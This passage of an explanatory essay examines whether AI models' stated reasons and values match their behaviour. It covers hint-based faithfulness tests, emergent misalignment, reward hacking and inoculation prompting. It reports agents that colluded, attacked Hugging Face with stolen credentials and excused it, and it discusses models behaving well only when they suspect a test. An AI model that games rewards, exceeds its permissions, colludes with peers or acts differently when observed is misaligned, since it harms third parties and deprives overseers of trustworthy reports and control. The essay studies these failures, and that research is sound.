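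In another experiment, researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint, but that didn't mention it, and attached it to the same question without the hint. When the original hint was the professor's, this made all three small models more likely to give the hinted answer. The reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence.

This is good evidence that the reasoning helped produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning accurately describes what produced it. Suppose a model argues that Mars spins fastest, and does so only because an expert named Mars. The argument may make the model more likely to answer "Mars", but a reader wouldn't learn from it why the model argued for Mars. Similarly, a bookkeeper who talks herself into calling a theft a loan may be influenced by her own argument.

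Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cue differs from inventing a reason. If a model considers the planets' sizes, can't decide, and lets the expert break the tie, its remarks about size are incomplete but true. If size played no part in its choice, it has invented a reason. The hint test gives the same result in both cases.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found stated reasons that were closer to invented ones. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and asked for a decision on each. In a test with 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans to members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed within a pair, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

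Claude rejected one of two applications with identical finances and approved the other. It treated the applicant's debts, relative to his income, as a decisive objection in the rejected application, but as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the approved one. The debts were the same, so they can't explain the different decisions. In the choice-blindness experiments, people similarly defended opinions they had never expressed.

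However, the effect was small, and almost any extra sentence might change a close decision, so we can't be sure that religion changed this one. The debts may also have counted against the applicant both times, while something else changed the decision. In that case, the debts were a real reason, but Claude exaggerated how much they mattered.

### Reasoning a task can't be done without

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its network. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that when a task needs more than this, the model has to write out some of its working and use it. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it.

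Dhoot and colleagues tested this argument by replacing the simple tag with a cue that the model had to work out. For example, the cue might require the model to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted option is C.

When the cues were harder, most of the models followed them without showing the calculation only about as often as they would have chosen the same wrong answer by chance. GPT-5.5's excess over chance fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder cues fairly often but nearly always wrote out the calculation. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, with an excess of 17 points, though it received a different kind of hard cue from the others.

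It is unclear why most models stopped following the cue. They may have been unable to work it out without writing, or less inclined to follow it once they had to spell it out. Either explanation is reassuring about current models, but the first depends on what a model can't do without writing, which varies between models. For example, most of them needed written working to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did.

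The models also tended to show their working even when they could have worked out a hard cue silently. For every combination of model and type of hard cue, they followed the cue without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training and that different training could remove it.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning may leave out something important. For example, a model that helps a client hide income from the tax office may have to write out a long series of calculations. These would show how it hid the income, but not necessarily why it agreed to help.

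### What the hint test can't show about moral choices

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tried the hint test on moral questions. They used 100 accounts in which people described something they had done and asked whether they were in the wrong. They picked cases in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a note that an expert thought otherwise. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave the same verdict as the expert in 37% of cases without the note and 95% with it.

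They also measured whether the reasoning affected the verdict by restarting the model many times from each step and counting how often it reached the same verdict. They counted a step as mattering if it changed this proportion by more than 10 percentage points. At least one step mattered in 58% of responses without the note and 15% of responses with it.

In one account, a man stopped a co-worker's unwanted advances by joking about her weight, and she cried. When given the expert's note, the model mentioned the expert in its reasoning, so it would pass the hint test. But its final explanation included the claim that the woman had suffered no real emotional distress, which is hard to believe given that she cried. The model reached the same verdict almost every time Du and colleagues restarted it, whatever point they started from. So a model can mention a cue and still give other reasons that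 may have had nothing to do with its verdict.

This measure can miss reasoning that matters. If a model would take the same necessary step every time, restarting it just before that step doesn't change the verdict. Qwen3-1.7B is also much smaller than the leading models, which may defer less readily to an unnamed expert.

Other experiments suggest that reasoning does affect models' moral choices. *MoReBench* (2025) reports a test on 30 moral cases in which researchers replaced the models' reasoning with arguments by human experts, some of which opposed the model's own choice. The content of the reasoning could change a model's choice, and the paper calls chains of thought "moderately faithful" in moral evaluation. But even if an expert's argument can change a model's choice, the reasoning the model writes itself might have no effect on that choice.

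*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) avoids this problem by looking at what models do after deliberating. Thinking about what was at stake before acting brought two models' choices closer to their own moral judgments than a non-moral task of the same length did. Llama-3.1 chose the option that broke a moral norm about 30% as often after moral deliberation as after the non-moral task. So the content of what the model wrote, and not just the extra writing, seems to have affected its choice. This doesn't show that any particular reason it gave did so.

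A model's moral language is a poor guide to whether its stated reasons affect its behaviour. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models nearly always justified themselves in terms that psychologists associate with the most mature stages of moral reasoning, but some of them chose actions that didn't match their justifications.

The hint test has further problems for moral questions. In the test with graduate-level questions, the cue was always wrong, so a model that followed it was clearly wrong too. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, and it may be sensible to give some weight to a thoughtful person's opinion. A model that changes its verdict after hearing an expert's view might be flattering the expert or reconsidering in good faith. Most moral verdicts also require no calculation, so a model can usually reach one without writing anything down.

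The test can also detect only the influence of the cue that researchers planted. For example, a model might advise a manager to report an accounting error, saying that the shareholders deserve the truth. If researchers add a note that the manager's boss would rather keep the error quiet, and the advice stays the same, they have learnt that the note didn't change the advice, but not whether the shareholders affected it. To find that out, they would need to change the shareholders' position, for instance by telling the model that the shareholders already know about the error. If the model gives the same advice but now says that the tax office deserves the truth, the shareholders probably weren't essential to its advice.

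## What an AI system's justifications show about its values

Suppose a model advises a manager to report an accounting error, citing the shareholders' interests, and tests show that this consideration did produce the advice. The stated reason is faithful, but it explains only one choice. A value is a stable disposition that guides an AI system's choices across situations, including ones unlike its training. A model that valued honesty towards shareholders would also recommend reporting the error if it had made the error itself, or if the subject came up halfway through a long programming task. We can't tell from one faithful reason whether it would.

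### Models learn to give good reasons

Language models learn to write from human text, which is full of moral argument, and some developers then train them on written accounts of good values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and tries to explain any rules in it so that Claude will understand the reasoning and ideally agree. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document in training, to help produce training text and to rank Claude's responses.

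Suppose a user asks a model to help him read his wife's email, and the model drafts two refusals. One says she has a right to privacy, and the other gives no reason. If the first ranks higher in training, the model will learn to give reasons like that one. It may also come to care about people's privacy, or it may learn only that remarks about privacy rank well. Either way, it will mention privacy the next time someone makes a similar request.

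The remarks could still be sincere, since children also learn moral language from other people and many come to mean what they say. But we should expect a model with this training to give good moral reasons whatever its dispositions are. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

Anthropic also thinks that training a model in a narrow habit often changes how the model sees itself. Suppose the company taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the person. Anthropic worries that Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

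### The same code in answer to a different request

Experimental evidence suggests that narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which a user wants help with a program and the assistant, unasked and without warning, supplies code with a security flaw. The models learnt to write insecure code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

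For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with user messages that explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students on a security course what to avoid. Neither group of models showed the wider misbehaviour. The insecure code was the same, so the users' messages must have made the difference. The researchers suggested that a teacher's request explains why the assistant writes bad code, without supposing that it means harm.

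MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in November 2025. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in other ways. They did so much less when the instructions during training said that reward hacking was allowed.

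However, the framing may restrict the misbehaviour to certain situations rather than prevent it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and asked it eight open questions, 100 times each. When they asked the questions plainly, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When they added that they were preparing materials for a class and that their purposes were legitimate, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One answer, to a question about women and men, was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The result may depend on the model, though, because the figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

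### Is the framing an excuse?

These results look a little like neutralization. A boy who tells himself he is only borrowing a car can go on believing that stealing is wrong, but if he takes it without any excuse, he might decide he is a thief and start lying and fighting as well. Similarly, the models that had an acceptable reason for writing insecure code seemed to treat it as a special case, while the other models' behavior changed much more broadly.

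But in both experiments, the framing changed whether the act was wrong. A teacher who asks for flawed code gives the assistant a good reason to write it, so an assistant that complies breaks no norm and needs no excuse. Similarly, an assistant that has permission to reward hack isn't cheating, just as students aren't cheating when they read notes the examiner let them bring.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report results that are even harder to explain as neutralization. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code during training and left it out during testing. This sentence doesn't justify anything, just as a thief doesn't excuse a theft by telling himself he is evil. Yet the model misbehaved far less than one trained without it.

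The method also works on habits that have nothing to do with morality. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without any added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and later removed it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that training on an example changes a model less when the model was already likely to produce it. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 98% of the time with it. Training on Spanish answers with the instruction present would then do little to change the model's general habits. The sentence about being evil would work the same way, by making bad code likely before any training on it. On this explanation, the framing matters because it makes the behaviour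 predictable, whether or not it also makes the behaviour acceptable.

The models that had no such framing may have acquired false moral beliefs, or they may have started to play a malicious character, as an actor can praise Nazis on stage without approving of them. The experiments counted misaligned answers, which would look the same in either case. There is some evidence against a change of belief, at least in the models trained on the teaching examples, because their misbehaviour comes and goes depending on whether someone mentions lesson materials. A man who had come to believe that women belong in the kitchen would still believe it when nobody mentioned them.

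So a model can learn different dispositions from the same conduct, depending on the context. But in all these experiments users or researchers supplied the context, so the results don't show that a model that made up its own justification for bad code would be any less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

### Stated values and choices

A more direct approach is to ask models what they value and compare their answers with what they choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used a psychological questionnaire that measures ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power, by asking people how much they identify with short descriptions of a person.

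To measure choices, the researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, study, relationships or everyday ethics. Two language models wrote responses to each post, one for each value, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. They counted how often each model chose each value. They also gave the questionnaire and a sample of the questions to 55 Americans, and kept the results of the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

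The correlation between the models' stated priorities and their choices averaged 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For people, it was 0.41. When researchers named a value and asked four of the models to pick the option that best expressed it, they were right 88.7% of the time, so the mismatch wasn't due to a failure to recognise the values.

This doesn't show that the models' statements were empty. Each correlation covers only ten values, so it isn't very precise. The choices were also hypothetical, and may have depended more on the situation than on the chooser's values. If someone asks how to pay off a credit card, the option that expresses security will probably be the best advice, even from an adviser who cares more about adventure. All ten models divided their choices among the values in almost the same way (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and so did the average person. But individual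 people varied much more, so the situations can't have fully determined the choices.

An earlier study, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), gives a more favourable picture. It compared GPT-4o-mini's answers about 56 values with the actions it chose in settings from twelve countries. The two were fairly close for most values but further apart for a few, such as independence and choosing one's own goals.

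Neither study shows where a stated value gets lost. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find out, by also recording which values appear in the model's reasoning before it writes a piece of dialogue. A value may appear in the reasoning but not the dialogue, or the reverse. If a model says it values honesty, reasons about honesty and then writes a lie, the problem arises between its reasoning and its action. But dialogue is also something the model writes, and it gives up nothing by writing an honest character.

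### What OpenAI's agents wrote about why they acted

We know more about the reasons some models gave during a real attack. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking problems. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

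OpenAI let three outside investigators examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the reasons 100 of the agents gave for joining the attack. Of these, 97 said they wanted to learn about or reach the program that would score their work, and 89 said they wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping or strengthening the group. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

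Almost none of this is moral justification, but many agents noted that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do, and some asked whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A person who wrote this would be neutralizing, and we would probably infer that he accepted the limit he was ignoring. The inference is weaker for an AI agent, because it has learnt from a great deal of human text in which people write "however" and then do what they already intended to do. The agent may have had no reluctance for the excuse to remove.

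The obvious test is to run the same agent again with a task it could solve, or without any peers, and see whether it still joins in. The investigators couldn't do this because they had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either. Researchers can often replay a model's decision, but in this case they were hardly better off than the bookkeeper's auditor.

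They could still compare what the agents wrote with what they did. Ethical doubts rarely changed an agent's behaviour, but there were exceptions:

- One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.
- Another went on using stolen credentials but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines.
- A third wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the others. One of them vetoed it as a way of manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan.

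The last two are like burglars who refuse to read the diary they find in a drawer. Some norm apparently affected what they did, but not the one against burglary. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials.

There is better evidence that the agents meant what they wrote about helping each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success so that others could learn from the results. Some of these agents sacrificed little, because they believed they would fail anyway. But others had plenty of time left, and one of them hesitated for this reason before agreeing. If a disposition to help peers did guide these agents, it led them to help each other cheat.

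The agents' reasoning may also be more candid than most justifications. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, and agents put false entries in at least 96 of the records, all apparently as small tests. Yet they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone was recording it. In this respect it is more like a wartime diary than court testimony. But Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on another AI model to search the records, and they warn that it could have missed things or misled them.

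### How much a statement is worth

We can estimate how much a statement should change our minds by asking how likely it would be if the system had the value and how likely if it didn't. All figures below are invented.

Suppose there are 200 AI systems, of which 100 value honesty and 100 don't, and we pick one at random. We ask whether it values honesty, and it says yes and gives excellent reasons. Because of how developers train these systems, 95 of those that value honesty would answer this way, and so would 90 of the others. The answer therefore raises the probability that our system values honesty from 50% to 95 out of 185, or about 51%.

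Now suppose that instead of asking the system, we watch what it does when honesty would put it at a disadvantage. Here 80 of the systems that value honesty behave honestly, and only 20 of the others do. If our system behaves honestly, it is one of these 100, of which 80 value honesty, so our confidence that it values honesty rises from 50% to 80%.

In general, we multiply the odds we started with by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

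odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the system has the value ÷ chance if it doesn't)

The ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, for the statement and 80 ÷ 20, or 4, for the conduct. It would take 26 independent statements to provide as much evidence as one observation of the conduct, and the statements wouldn't be independent. A system that has learnt to praise honesty will praise it the twenty-sixth time for the same reason as the first, so the later statements add almost no evidence.

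An unexpected answer can be more informative. Only 5 of the 15 systems that would fail to say they value honesty do value it, so if ours fails to say so, the chance that it values honesty drops to a third. For the same reason, LaFollette's admission about segregation was good evidence. Still, a system that claims to love lying may only be role-playing.

Some conduct is weaker evidence of a model's values than the conduct in this example. A model will probably refuse a blunt request to help defraud the user's grandmother, but developers train models to refuse such requests, so a model that didn't care about the grandmother would probably refuse too. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question about a stranger's problem is also weak evidence, because the model gives up nothing by choosing either answer.

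The best evidence that a system has a value comes from situations in which a system without it would probably act differently. Suppose an agent that handles complaints for an electricity company discovers that it has mistakenly overcharged 40 customers by $3 each. None of them has noticed, and the company judges the agent by how many cases it closes per hour. If the agent stops to report the mistake, that is fairly good evidence that it values honesty or cares about the customers. The evidence is stronger if nothing like this came up in its training.

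We could then set up a case in which the reason it gives no longer applies, much like taking away a wrongdoer's excuse while leaving the temptation as it was. If it says it reported the mistake because customers shouldn't lose money, we could have the mistake undercharge them instead. An agent that reports only overcharges may care about customers' money, as it says. One that reports both probably cares about something else as well, such as accurate records. If it reports neither when its supervisor is away, its stated concern for customers had little effect on what it did.

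### When a model recognises a test

An agent might also report the overcharge because it suspects that the company is testing it. A system that didn't care about honesty, but wanted people to trust it, would then have good reason to be honest. For example, an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would refund the $3 if doing so helped it get control of a factory.

Suppose that systems without the value recognise half of all tests, and behave as well in those tests as systems with the value. They then behave honestly in 80% of the tests they recognise and 20% of the rest, or 50% overall. Honest behaviour then raises our confidence that a system has the value from 50% to only 62%, instead of 80%. If systems without the value recognise every test, honest behaviour doesn't raise our confidence at all, because both kinds of system behave honestly in 80% of tests.

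A model's belief that it is being checked can affect its behavior even if the belief is false. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that OpenAI wasn't using, when they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out illegitimately. A model could just as easily behave well because it wrongly believes it is being observed.

Bad conduct in a test can also mislead us, because a model might think that nothing it does there is real. That belief doesn't seem to explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents knew they were doing set problems, but the investigators found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of its task.

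Tests can also give the wrong result when a model isn't trying to please anyone. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on data containing 20% insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to format them like code.

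Someone who tested either model only with ordinary questions would have concluded that it was harmless. It might be wrong to say either that such a model has a value or that it lacks it, because it may behave as if it had the value in most situations but not in others. People can be like this too. A man can be gentle at home and cruel at work, for example. But we can usually guess which situations bring out the worst in a person, whereas few people would think to test a model by asking about a fishing trip.

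Developers can try to avoid these problems by reading records of a model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test and where unexpected subjects come up. But most ordinary work offers little temptation, so a model without good values may behave well there too. If researchers add temptation, for instance by giving the model access to an unlocked account while its supervisor is away, they can learn more about its values, but the situation also looks more like a test.
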